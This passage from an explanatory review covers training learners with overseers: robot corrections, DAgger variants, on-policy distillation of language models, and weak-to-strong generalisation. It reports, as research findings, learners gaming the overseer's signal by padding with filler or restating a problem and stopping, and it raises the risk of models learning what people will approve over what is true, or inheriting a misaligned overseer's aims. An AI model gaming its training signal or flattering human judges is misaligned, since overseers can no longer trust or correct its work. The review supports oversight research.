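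Reaction time is another limit. The stationary vehicles in Kelly and colleagues' driving task were about 30 metres apart. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in a second, so an overseer who takes one second to notice an error and grab the wheel has already used nearly half the gap. Kelly and colleagues' trials on a real car needed a safety driver as well as the driver who supplied the corrections. ROVE also uses two people for one robot, but its handover would be too slow for a moving car. A supervisor watches for trouble and pauses the robot, which can wait at its whiteboard while an operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment copies its posture and then takes control.

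Robot arms need simpler equipment and fairly few demonstrations per task:

| System | Operator's controls | Demonstrations per task | Training per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | SpaceMouse | 20–30 | 1–2.5 hours |
| SiLRI | a second arm that moves with the robot, and a foot pedal | 20 | 40–65 minutes |
| Q-OIL, one arm | SpaceMouse | 10–20 | up to 10,000 steps |

*ReF-HIL* (2026), a more recent system for one arm, also starts each task with 20 successful demonstrations and uses a SpaceMouse for corrections.

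During training, the overseer mostly watches. In the backpack task, the person controlled the robot for 18.1% of Q-OIL's training steps, but had to pay attention for the rest and put the bottle and backpack back by hand after each attempt. SiLRI's eight tasks required nearly six and a half hours of supervised training for a single method. The SiLRI paper acknowledges that this is slow compared with human learning, since even an unskilled operator can usually hang the knot after a few minutes of practice, while the robot needed at least an hour.

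More help is not always better, either. The SiLRI experiments found that robots became dependent on people who corrected every small mistake. Operators therefore followed a set of guidelines:

1. Complete the first three to five attempts for the robot.
2. After that, let the robot continue even if it goes badly off course, until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier there on the next attempt.
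4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The paper concedes that people can't follow these rules strictly. The rules also require the overseer to remember where earlier attempts failed and to hold back while the robot is visibly failing. Holding back is reasonable only when failure has minor consequences.

Larger programmes need far more human work before corrections begin. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a general model for controlling robots on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and types of robot. For one person, 20,000 hours is about 11 years of full-time work. For each new task, people then marked attempts as successes or failures and could take over to correct mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this later training more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure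 rate. One trained robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption.

Physical Intelligence, which developed the model, has also published figures from businesses that use its related model π0.6. At a customer site of the robotics company Ultra, a robot packed orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. Adding data from Weave, another partner, to the pre-training halved interventions. The companies reported these figures themselves and chose which settings to present.

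If 96.4% is a share of working time, each robot needs a person for 3.6% of it, or about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One operator could then serve at most 27 robots, and only if no two ever needed help at once. If ten robots need help independently, then whenever one needs it, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. At the 18.1% intervention rate of the backpack training, the limit would be five robots per operator. Even these limits assume the operator doesn't have to watch the robots to know when to step in.

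### Calling the overseer only when necessary

Several versions of DAgger replace the watching person with an automatic alarm. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them on simulated robots, using trained policies as overseers.

An earlier method, SafeDAgger, trains a second model to predict whether the learner's action will be close to the overseer's, and calls the overseer when the model predicts it won't be. LazyDAgger adds a second threshold to avoid rapid switching, so the overseer takes over when the predicted difference is large and returns control only once it is much smaller. EnsembleDAgger uses the disagreement among several copies of the learner to decide when to call the overseer. TubeDAgger doesn't use the learner's actions. Before training, it calculates the range of states the overseer is likely to reach at each moment of the task, which forms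 a tube through time. The overseer takes over when the learner gets too close to the edge of the tube and returns control when the learner is safely back inside.

Lemmel and colleagues counted how often control changed hands before the learner could do the task alone. This is also a sensible measure of the burden on human overseers, because people tend to do badly when they first take over. The paper contains two sets of counts that differ widely, but in both, TubeDAgger has the lowest count or ties for it on all four main tasks. For a running robot called the half-cheetah, the counts in one set are 84 switches for TubeDAgger, 109 for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger. In the other set, they are about 31, 66 and 316.

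TubeDAgger's fewer switches came with a lower reward on the half-cheetah task. Its learner ended with 9,135, compared with 10,197 for LazyDAgger and 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger, which used five times as many parameters. Fewer switches also do not necessarily mean less work for the overseer, because each takeover may last longer. TubeDAgger has the highest figure on this task in a separate tally of the overseer's actions, though the tally's unit is unclear.

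A badly chosen intervention threshold can ruin the training. The table shows the reward LazyDAgger's learner earned on two balancing tasks as the overseer became slower to step in. Lemmel and colleagues count the single pendulum as solved at a reward of 1,000 and the double pendulum at 5,000.

| Difference at which the overseer takes over | Difference at which it returns control | Single pendulum | Double pendulum |
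|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 8,953 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 8,863 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,692 |
| 3 | 1 | 710 | 1,928 |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | 268 |

On the double pendulum, the second and third rows have the same takeover threshold, so the learner lost more than two thirds of its reward only because the overseer handed back control too early. TubeDAgger was less sensitive to its thresholds, but at the most permissive setting its reward on the half-cheetah fell from 7,338 to −340. In that setting, the overseer waited until the learner reached the edge of the tube and handed back control almost as soon as the learner was back inside. A tube that is too wide has a similar effect, because the overseer rarely steps in and the learner stops improving too soon.

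The alarms also fail in different ways when the learner is better than its overseer. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger interrupt the learner when its actions differ from the overseer's, as the action rule does in the van example. TubeDAgger allows unusual actions in familiar states, but it would stop the bold driver in the oncoming lane if the overseer had never driven there.

Lemmel and colleagues assume that the overseer is more confident of success the closer a state is to the centre of the tube. Their rule therefore calls on the overseer where that confidence is lowest. In the simulations, the trained policies handled these states well enough for the learner to succeed. If the tube were built from recordings of a person's routine driving, the rule would call on that person in situations the recordings had never shown them handling.

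## Building an overseer stronger than the learner

A program can supervise for days without becoming less reliable. Its builders can often make it much better at the task than the learner by giving it something the learner lacks, such as the exact state of the world, a larger network or more time to compute. This mainly requires a simulator, computing power or an earlier round of training, instead of an operator's hours.

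### Planners and privileged information

The planner that Ross and colleagues used for Super Mario Bros. had full access to the game's internal state and was close to optimal. It labelled 100,000 states over 20 rounds, which is about five and a half hours of play at five decisions per second. A person would have had to choose the right setting for four buttons five times a second while the learner controlled the game.

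The learner chose each button by applying a linear formula to 27,152 yes-or-no features, most of which described the image around Mario. Its best version covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long, and Ross and colleagues consider them fairly easy for an average human player. With an almost perfect overseer, then, the learner got through about 70% of an easy stage. A stronger overseer could hardly have improved this result, so the learner was probably limited by what a linear formula could do with those features.

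This kind of planner needs a simulator that it can run forward from any state. A game provides one, but for a robot somebody has to build it. Bagnell, in *Learning by Cheating*, a set of lecture slides, gives a general recipe:

1. Build a simulator of the task.
2. Train a policy in the simulator, or use a planner, with whatever privileged information makes the problem easier.
3. Let the learner act in the simulator with only the inputs it will have in the real world, such as camera images, while the overseer from step 2 corrects it.
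4. Put the learner to work in the real world and, if necessary, continue its training there by reinforcement learning.

Bagnell's examples include drones, walking robots and a driving system by Chen and colleagues, whose paper has the same title as the slides. In that system, the overseer has a map that shows the lanes, the other vehicles and the traffic lights, so it can learn to drive without learning to see. The learner has only a camera, but it can get the overseer's action for any situation the simulator produces.

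Most of the work is in steps 1 and 2. For robots that feel objects through a soft fingertip, the simulator has to reproduce the sensor's readings as well as the movement. Bagnell's slides report speed-ups of more than 200 times for simulating one kind of reading and more than 300 times for another. Real sensors also differ slightly from one another, so the training has to vary the simulated images at random.

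### Search as the overseer

Search can turn the learner into its own overseer. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017 with the board game Hex, a neural network suggests promising moves and a search program explores where they lead. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network then learns to predict the search's choices, which improves the next search.

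DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, used this method without any human games. Its search ran 1,600 simulations for each move, and the network learned to predict both the move the search chose and the winner of the game. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take roughly 1.6 trillion simulations at 200 moves per game.

In a longer run, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network chose its moves alone. The overseer stayed far ahead because it was the learner plus extra computation for search. Both improved using information from the rules of Go, which the search applied exactly, and from the result of each game. The method therefore needs a task in which a program can simulate the consequences of an action and score the outcome.

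### A larger language model as the overseer

With language models, the simplest stronger overseer is an existing model that is larger or has had more training. Li and colleagues used a coding model with 30 billion parameters, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to train learners with 4 and 8 billion. The learners had to fix reported bugs in real software projects, and a fix counted if it passed the project's tests. The table shows what percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified benchmark tasks each learner solved.

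| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning the overseer's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Learner starts, overseer finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, control changing turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The reinforcement learning runs used a smaller set of 293 tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable with the rest. The method in the fifth row passes control to the overseer much as AggreVaTe does, but the learner still copies actions instead of learning their values. Li and colleagues note that on-policy expert corrections, a method by Lauffer and colleagues, also hands over control once partway through a run.

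The overseer was better than its learners but far from reliable. To collect runs for cloning, Li and colleagues had it attempt all 2,338 training tasks once, and 684 of its fixes (29%) passed the tests. On 100 held-out tasks from the same collection, the best 4B and 8B learners solved 17% and 19%. The overseer could still more than double the learners' success rates.

Training ran on four A100 processors, in five rounds of 512 tasks each. If each run lasted 40 turns, about the usual length of the learners' own runs, the overseer had to write around 100,000 labels. The overseer also acted in many of those turns. Its probability of acting fell from 100% in the first round to 60% in the third and stayed there, although the theory behind DAgger requires the average probability across rounds to tend to zero.

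Li and colleagues keep the overseer so involved because, they argue, a weak learner acting alone often gets stuck early, and the overseer then labels states from which little can be achieved. Their results fit this explanation. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B learner trained with DAgger solved 20% of a 100-task subset of the benchmark, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation.

### An overseer that knows too much

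Suppose opening one of two doors earns 10 points and opening the other loses 10. The overseer knows which is which and always opens the right one. The learner doesn't know, but it can give up 1 point to look through a window first. The left door is correct in half of the overseer's runs and the right door in the other half, and the learner can't see anything that distinguishes the two kinds of run. The best copy of the overseer's behaviour opens each door half the time and earns 0 on average, whereas looking first would earn 10 − 1 = 9.

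The overseer never looks through the window, because looking loses a point and the overseer already knows the correct door. More recordings don't change this, and neither do live labels from DAgger. If the learner happens to look, the overseer names the correct door, so the learner can learn how to use what it saw. But at the start, the overseer's label is always a door and never the window. Weihs, Jain and colleagues named this problem the "imitation gap" in 2021.

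AggreVaTe, which labels actions with the reward that follows them, solves this version of the problem. Opening either door is worth 0 on average, while looking and then letting the overseer choose a door is worth 9. But if the window is in a corridor that leads to the doors, the learner must decide between looking and walking on. If the overseer takes over after that decision, walking on is worth 10, because the overseer opens the right door, and looking is worth 9. The learner therefore walks past the window, reaches the doors without the overseer and has to guess.

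Each label in the corridor gives the value an action would have if the learner knew everything from the next step on. Bagnell identifies this as the Q-MDP approximation, a known shortcut for planning with incomplete information, and notes that it fails when the learner must explore deliberately. These labels would mislead the learner even if it were as skilled as the overseer, whereas the earlier problem with AggreVaTe was that the overseer might be better at finishing.

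### When the learner finds out anyway

An informed overseer causes less trouble if the learner discovers the missing fact during the task. In Bagnell's test of this, the learner chooses 100 times in a row among several doors, one of which is correct. The overseer knows which door is correct, but the learner sees only whether each choice succeeded.

In one trial with DAgger, the learner tried four wrong doors, found the right one on the fifth attempt and stayed with it. Nobody had demonstrated this search. After a door fails, the overseer always labels some other door as the one to choose, so a learner that imitates the labels chooses among the doors it hasn't ruled out.

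In a trial with behaviour cloning, the learner chose the same wrong door all 100 times. A faultless overseer always repeats its previous choice, so the rule "do what you did last time" fits recordings of its choices perfectly. Bagnell describes the same failure in a program that decides when a car should change lanes. The program matched human drivers with 99% accuracy on recorded data, but it had learned to repeat its own previous decision, so it didn't abort lane changes when it should have.

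Bagnell shows that a version of DAgger's usual bound holds in such tasks. If the learner's experience eventually reveals what the overseer knows, the learner's disagreement with the overseer and its average shortfall per step both tend to zero. In the successful trial, the learner lost only four of 100 attempts. The guarantee doesn't help in the two-door example, where the learner has a single attempt and must decide to look before making it.

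### Closing the imitation gap

One remedy is to let the learner finish some runs itself. In the corridor, a learner that has walked past the window earns 0 on average. If the overseer finishes with probability β and the learner otherwise, walking on is worth 10β. Looking is worth 9 whoever finishes, provided that DAgger's labels or some practice have already taught the learner to open the door it saw to be correct. The labels therefore favour looking whenever β is below 0.9. LOLS usually sets β to 0.5, which would make walking on worth 5. This remedy also needs a measured reward.

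Weihs, Jain and colleagues proposed deciding state by state how far to trust the overseer. Their method trains an additional policy purely by imitation. Where this policy matches the overseer, the learner mostly imitates too. Where it can't, the overseer is probably using information the learner lacks, so the learner relies more on reinforcement learning. At the two doors, the imitating policy is right only half the time, so the learner relies more on the reward and can learn from it to look.

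Another option is to give the overseer only the learner's information and let it compute for longer. This overseer would look through the window and could demonstrate this to the learner. But planning under uncertainty is much harder than planning with the full state, so the overseer loses the shortcut that made it strong.

A similar gap could arise when a language model is trained by a copy of itself that has the reference solution in its prompt. The copy doesn't need to test a guess or check a result, and may give these steps low probability even though the learner needs them.

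### When the strongest language model teaches least

Overseers without privileged information can also be poor teachers. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with four overseers. The strongest, a 4B model with extra reinforcement learning, averaged 65.4% on seven benchmarks, against 50.2% for a 1.7B model with the same kind of training. According to the paper, the strongest overseer was the least effective of the four.

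The size of the effect is uncertain. The text describes a learner stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but the results table gives 9.4% for the basic method and 13.5% for an improved one. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the basic method brought the learner to 26.7% with the 4B overseer and 28.1% with the 1.7B one. This 1.4-point gap is weak evidence that the stronger overseer did harm, but the learner clearly did not benefit from that overseer's much higher score.

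The order reversed when the learner was Qwen3-1.7B, which had already had further training. Over four competitions, this learner averaged 33.4% with the 1.7B overseer, the same as the overseer's own average. The 4B overseer averaged 54.0%, about 20 points higher, but the learner averaged only one point more with it, 34.4%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to how the overseer grades the learner's answers. They average the token signals described earlier over each answer, then subtract the average for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. If correct answers average −0.4 and wrong ones −0.2, the difference is −0.2, and training discourages correct answers more than wrong ones. With the 4B overseer and the base learner, the difference stayed negative throughout training. With the 1.7B overseer, it started negative but later became positive, and the learner's accuracy rose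 late in training. A strong model can apparently give a correct answer low probabilities because it would have written the solution differently.

The learner can also improve its average signal without reasoning better. If 100 tokens of faulty reasoning have a total signal of −50, the average is −0.5 per token. Adding 900 tokens of filler with a signal of zero brings the average to −0.05. The learner can also restate the problem in words to which the overseer assigns high probability, then stop before the difficult part. Wang and colleagues observed both behaviors, and accuracy fell as the signal improved. Limiting extreme signals reduced the problem and raised the base learner's average score with the 4B overseer from 26.7% to 28.1%.

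When Wang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained base model caught up with the trained ones. This suggests that even when training succeeded, the overseers mainly made the learner more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally.

### Overseers that fail every problem

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, directly tested whether the overseer must be able to solve the training problems. For each of two learners, they chose two overseers. One was a larger model trained the same way as the learner, and the other had been through additional reinforcement learning. They assembled 7,000 mathematics problems that both overseers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows each learner's average score on six competitions after on-policy distillation.

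| Learner and its score before | Overseer | Trained on problems the overseer failed | Trained on problems the overseer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, 25.5% | JustRL-1.5B (extra training) | 31.6% | 29.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, 25.5% | R1-Distill-7B (larger) | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 13.0% | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (extra training) | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 13.0% | Qwen3-8B (larger) | 14.2% | 13.2% |

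The overseers with extra training improved their learners even on problems the overseers themselves had failed, while the larger models taught their learners almost nothing on problems the larger models had solved. Each overseer's failures were judged from a single attempt, so it might have solved some of those problems on another try. The failed problems were probably also harder, which could have made them better training material. Neither caveat explains why the larger models were so ineffective on the problems they solved.

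This is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues. An overseer that can't finish a problem may still favour the better of two next steps, and on-policy distillation uses only those step-by-step preferences.

Yang and colleagues argue that the learner learns both which continuations to consider and when to consider several. They measure the second with entropy, which is high where a model is uncertain about the next token. In one example, the learner confidently predicts "point", while the overseer divides its probability between "let" and "suppose", either of which would open a new line of reasoning. The larger models were uncertain in much the same places as the learners from the start, so the learners could learn little from them about when to consider several continuations.

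To check that an overseer's entropy matters, Yang and colleagues built artificial overseers. At every position, they flattened or sharpened one model's probabilities until the entropy matched another model's, leaving the ranking of tokens unchanged. One of these overseers combined the learner's own rankings with the entropy of JustRL-1.5B. After 100 training steps, it had raised the learner's score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the real JustRL-1.5B. An unaltered copy of the learner would have produced no gain, so the improvement came from JustRL-1.5B's entropy. In the reverse test, a good overseer given a poor overseer's entropy kept most of its effect, so its rankings mattered as well.

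JustRL-1.5B is the same model as its learner, but after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. What it taught the learner came originally from the reward in that training. The training had to come first, and anyone who only wanted a good 1.5B model could have stopped there.

The overseer with the highest benchmark score can improve a learner much less than a lower-scoring one. Yang and colleagues tried five overseers for R1-Distill-1.5B, and the highest-scoring, the 7B model Skywork-OR1, improved the learner by 3.5 points, while Nemotron-1.5B improved it by 11.0. For Qwen3-1.7B, the highest-scoring overseer was also the best teacher. The similarity between the entropy patterns of learner and overseer before training predicted the gains much better than benchmark scores did. Lower similarity meant a larger gain, and ranking the five overseers this way gave the correct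 order for both learners. Yang and colleagues call this result preliminary, since it rests on ten pairings of small models, all in mathematics.

### Stopping the corrections early

A good overseer can also become less useful over the course of a single answer. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examined a 30B overseer and a 1.7B learner on 500 training problems. Towards the end of the learner's answers, the overseer still disagreed with it on average, but the signal varied much less from token to token, so the learner had less indication of which tokens deserved criticism.

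The remedy measures how clearly the overseer prefers its first choice to its second among the tokens the learner is most likely to write next. It averages this margin over each sentence. If a statistical test finds a lasting drop, the learner receives no corrections after that point. For the 1.7B learner, this raised the average score on five benchmarks from 36.8% to 40.1%. Cutting off the corrections at random points worked less well, so the gain did not come simply from training on shorter passages.

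Li and colleagues' software agents avoid the same difficulty in another way. Their overseer takes at least 60% of the turns, so it can often bring a run back on course before the learner has gone too far wrong for a correction to help. The overseer must therefore act as well as grade, and on every extra turn it takes, the learner does not see what its own choice would have led to.

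## Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Large language models learn a great deal in pre-training that small ones do not. If a small model labels examples for a large one, it will make some mistakes that the large model could have avoided, and training on those labels may teach the large model to repeat them. But the labels may instead only show the large model which task to perform, so that it performs the task better than the small model can. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a stronger model outperforms the weaker overseer whose labels trained it.

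In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones, using small models in place of people. They were concerned that future systems may produce work that people cannot evaluate reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code, while training still depends on human judgements.

### The 2023 experiments

For each task, Burns and colleagues followed the same steps.

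1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This model becomes the overseer.
2. Let the overseer label examples it has not seen.
3. Fine-tune a large model, the learner, on the overseer's labels.
4. For comparison, fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The pre-trained models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest. Each example required a single decision, so the overseer never had to correct a learner partway through a task.

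Suppose the overseer scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the learner trained on the overseer's labels reaches 72%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between overseer and ceiling that the learner covers:

PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20 = 0.6

The PGR is negative if the learner ends up worse than its overseer, 0 if the two perform equally well, and 1 if flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. The measure is unstable when the gap between the overseer and the ceiling is small. If the ceiling in this example were 62%, one extra point of accuracy would raise the PGR by 0.5.

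There were three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the learner gets larger | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
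| Language tasks | over 20% even with very weak overseers, often over 50% for the largest learners | PGR rises | confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest overseers, up to more than 40% when the gap is small | PGR falls | intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low | extra training on the conversations |

Learners outperformed their overseers in nearly every pairing. The weakest results came from reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

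In chess, the smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for a third, which labelled them for the final learner. Using several small steps instead of one large one raised the PGR, especially for the largest learners, but it helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Training the learner first on the conversations themselves, without showing it which responses people preferred, added 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR in reward modelling.

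### Letting the learner disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the learner whenever it departs from the overseer's label. The best-known addition is the confidence loss, a term that strengthens the learner's own prediction. If the label is "yes" but the learner gives "no" a fairly high probability, the two terms favour different answers, and the learner can keep its own.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest overseer and the largest learner. A GPT-4 learner with a roughly GPT-2-level overseer performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. For smaller learners, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because trusting the learner's predictions helps only if the learner is right more often than the overseer when they disagree.

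The better answers came mainly from the learner's prior knowledge. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the correct answer from the learner's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, its accuracy averaged 72%. This rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the learner on the overseer's flawed labels before training the classifier on correct ones. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to find in the learner's activations. The largest models also needed little instruction, since on many tasks five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning.

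The overseer still helped, because it had learned the task from correct labels. It made mistakes because its ability was limited, but its labels as a whole indicated the right task.

### When the learner copies the mistakes

Prior knowledge did not fully keep the learners from copying their overseers' errors. Burns and colleagues found that, in all three kinds of task, plain fine-tuning often produced learners whose agreement with their overseers was noticeably higher than the overseers' accuracy. For example, if an overseer labels 100 questions and gets 60 right, a learner that agrees with it on 75 must share at least 15 of its wrong answers.

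The copying grew worse during training. When the gap between the models was large, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell before the learner had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. When Burns and colleagues used the overseer's labels to decide when to stop, the PGR was 10 points lower than at the best moment.

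More data would not solve this. Even with unlimited examples, a learner that fits its overseer's labels perfectly is a perfect copy of the overseer, so its PGR is zero. Averaging over random errors would not help either, because a weak model tends to fail on particular kinds of question. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar result in a theoretical setting, where training on weak labels does not lead to the correct answer however many labels there are. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds and concludes from them that the overseer must generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the learner must not train on the overseer's labels for too long.

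In a more encouraging result from 2023, larger learners agreed with their overseers' errors less often than smaller learners did, even though they had more capacity to copy those errors.

### Which mistakes the learner inherits

Later theory explains why some of an overseer's errors are hard for a strong model to copy. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises work from 2024 showing that a strong model can surpass its overseer if it cannot fit the overseer's mistakes, and that the gain is related to this misfit. For example, a small model might treat every review containing the word "not" as negative. A large model could easily learn that simple rule. But if the small model's errors depend on quirks of its internal workings, the large model may find no simple pattern to copy and rely on what the reviews mean instead.

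*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this exact for linear learners, such as a linear formula fitted on top of a frozen network. In the simplest case, the learner's average squared error is the error it would have with correct labels, plus the part of the overseer's error that it can reproduce. Suppose the learner's error with correct labels would be 2, and the overseer's error is 5, split into components of 4 and 1. A learner that can reproduce only the smaller component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3 and beats the overseer, while one that can reproduce only the larger has an error of 2 + 4 = 6 and does worse. So an overseer's accuracy does not determine how useful it is as a teacher, even when the learner is better than the overseer, just as it did not for the stronger overseers in the previous section.

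*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that an overseer with 70% accuracy could raise a learner from 60% to 75% because the two models know different things. Its experiments measured how similar the overseer's answers were to the untrained learner's, using 12 pairs of openly available models and 15 of the language tasks from 2023. Li and Cai summarise such experiments as showing that gains depend on both accuracy and how well the two models complement each other.

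It is hard to tell in advance whether an overseer's labels will help. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the overseers' labels, the inputs and the trained learners are all identical, and only the correct answers differ. When the learner is trained on the labels of one particular overseer, its error is 1 higher than that overseer's in the first case and 3 lower in the second. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these cases, but some correct labels can. Li and Cai also show that the number of correct labels needed to choose among several overseers depends on how many differences between the resulting learners remain unresolved, not on the size of the learner's representation. Their proofs do not cover fine-tuning a whole language model, which is not linear.

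### When the weaker overseer makes things worse

The gains of 2023 do not always hold in new conditions. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested learners on data that differed from the training data. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels often left the strong model worse than its overseers, a negative PGR. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the strong one. On the shifted data, RAVEN outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% and gave more weight to the more accurate overseers. On data similar to the training data, it matched or surpassed existing methods.

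Another remedy is to use fewer of the overseer's labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some of the weak model's labels harm the strong model. They trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, and used the strong model's own answers as labels for those. This outperformed their comparison methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead estimates which of the weak model's labels are correct and trains on those. It draws on evidence that a model's internal activations can reflect the correct answer even when its output is wrong.

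These methods deal with honest mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned weak model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, may pass those aims on to the strong model. The paper lists this as a limitation and does not test it.

### Why people are a harder case than small models

Burns and colleagues point out that their learners may have found it unusually easy to avoid copying the small models' errors, because pre-training had not taught them to predict those errors. A model trained on human writing, however, learns in detail what people think and say. If people label its answers, it may learn to predict what a person would say more easily than what is true. The encouraging result for larger learners could then reverse.

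The knowledge was also unusually accessible. Books and web pages contain many human answers to questions like those in the language tasks, so the learner had probably seen people do such tasks well. A system that surpasses people will have no examples of superhuman work to read, and its extra ability may be harder to bring out with labels. In a partial test of this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for newer vision models that had learned from images without any labels. The newer models still surpassed AlexNet by a wide margin.

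Another difference is that the experiments had correct answers, which are needed to calculate the PGR and to choose when to stop training. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Nobody could make such checks on work that no person can evaluate. Li and Cai's result makes this gap serious, because without correct answers an improvement and a deterioration can look the same.

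The 2023 tasks were also narrow, with learners mostly choosing between two answers. Burns and colleagues did not train a model against the reward models they produced. A reward model that is right on most ordinary responses may fail when another model is trained against it, because that training favors responses the reward model overrates.

### Training on what changed

On-policy distillation corrects every token, so a weaker overseer has many more chances to do harm. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, measured the effect on R1-Distill-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Its overseer, which scored 51.3%, was JustRL-1.5B, the small model from the previous section that had received extra reinforcement learning. After training to match the overseer's token probabilities,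 the learner scored about 50%, as the bounds for copying would suggest.

But JustRL-1.5B had improved a great deal. Before its reinforcement learning, the same small model scored 28.5%. Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, uses both versions of the small model and trains the learner on the difference between them. For each token, the signal is

log(probability after reinforcement learning) − log(probability before it)

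If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.5 and JustRL-1.5B gives it 0.05, ordinary on-policy distillation discourages the token. But if the small model gave it 0.01 before reinforcement learning, Direct-OPD computes log(0.05/0.01), about +1.6, and encourages it. The token is still unlikely under the small model, but reinforcement learning made it five times as likely.

With this signal, the 7B learner's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1% on AIME 2024 and from 40.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B, which started much further above the overseer, improved from 72.5% to 77.6% on AIME 2024 and from 65.6% to 68.8% on AIME 2025. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem.

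### Why the difference acts as a reward

The reason lies in a common form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀ be the small model before training, r(y) the reward for answer y, and β the strength of the penalty. For one prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

To find the best policy, define π₁(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π₁(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the sum above leaves

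β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₁(y))

The sum that remains is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far π is from π₁. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are equal. The maximum is therefore at π = π₁, and taking logarithms of the definition gives

log π₁(y) − log π₀(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Apart from that constant and the scale 1/β, the log-probability difference equals the reward.

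Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4. A small model that is right 20% of the time becomes right about 65% of the time. A larger learner that is already right 70% of the time would get worse by imitating it. If the learner instead trains on the difference, with a penalty of strength 1 for leaving its starting point, its odds rise by the same factor and it becomes right about 95% of the time.

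The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward also divides into one number per token. As a shortcut, Direct-OPD credits each token only with its own number, ignoring any effect on later tokens. It also considers only the tokens that the learner rates as most likely.

The extra information here comes from the checkable reward used to train the small model. A program compared the model's answers with known solutions, and the two versions of the model preserve what it learned from the results. The small model did not have to solve problems as well as the 7B learner, as long as it improved in a direction that was also an improvement for the learner. This method cannot produce such a pair of models where nobody can check the answers.

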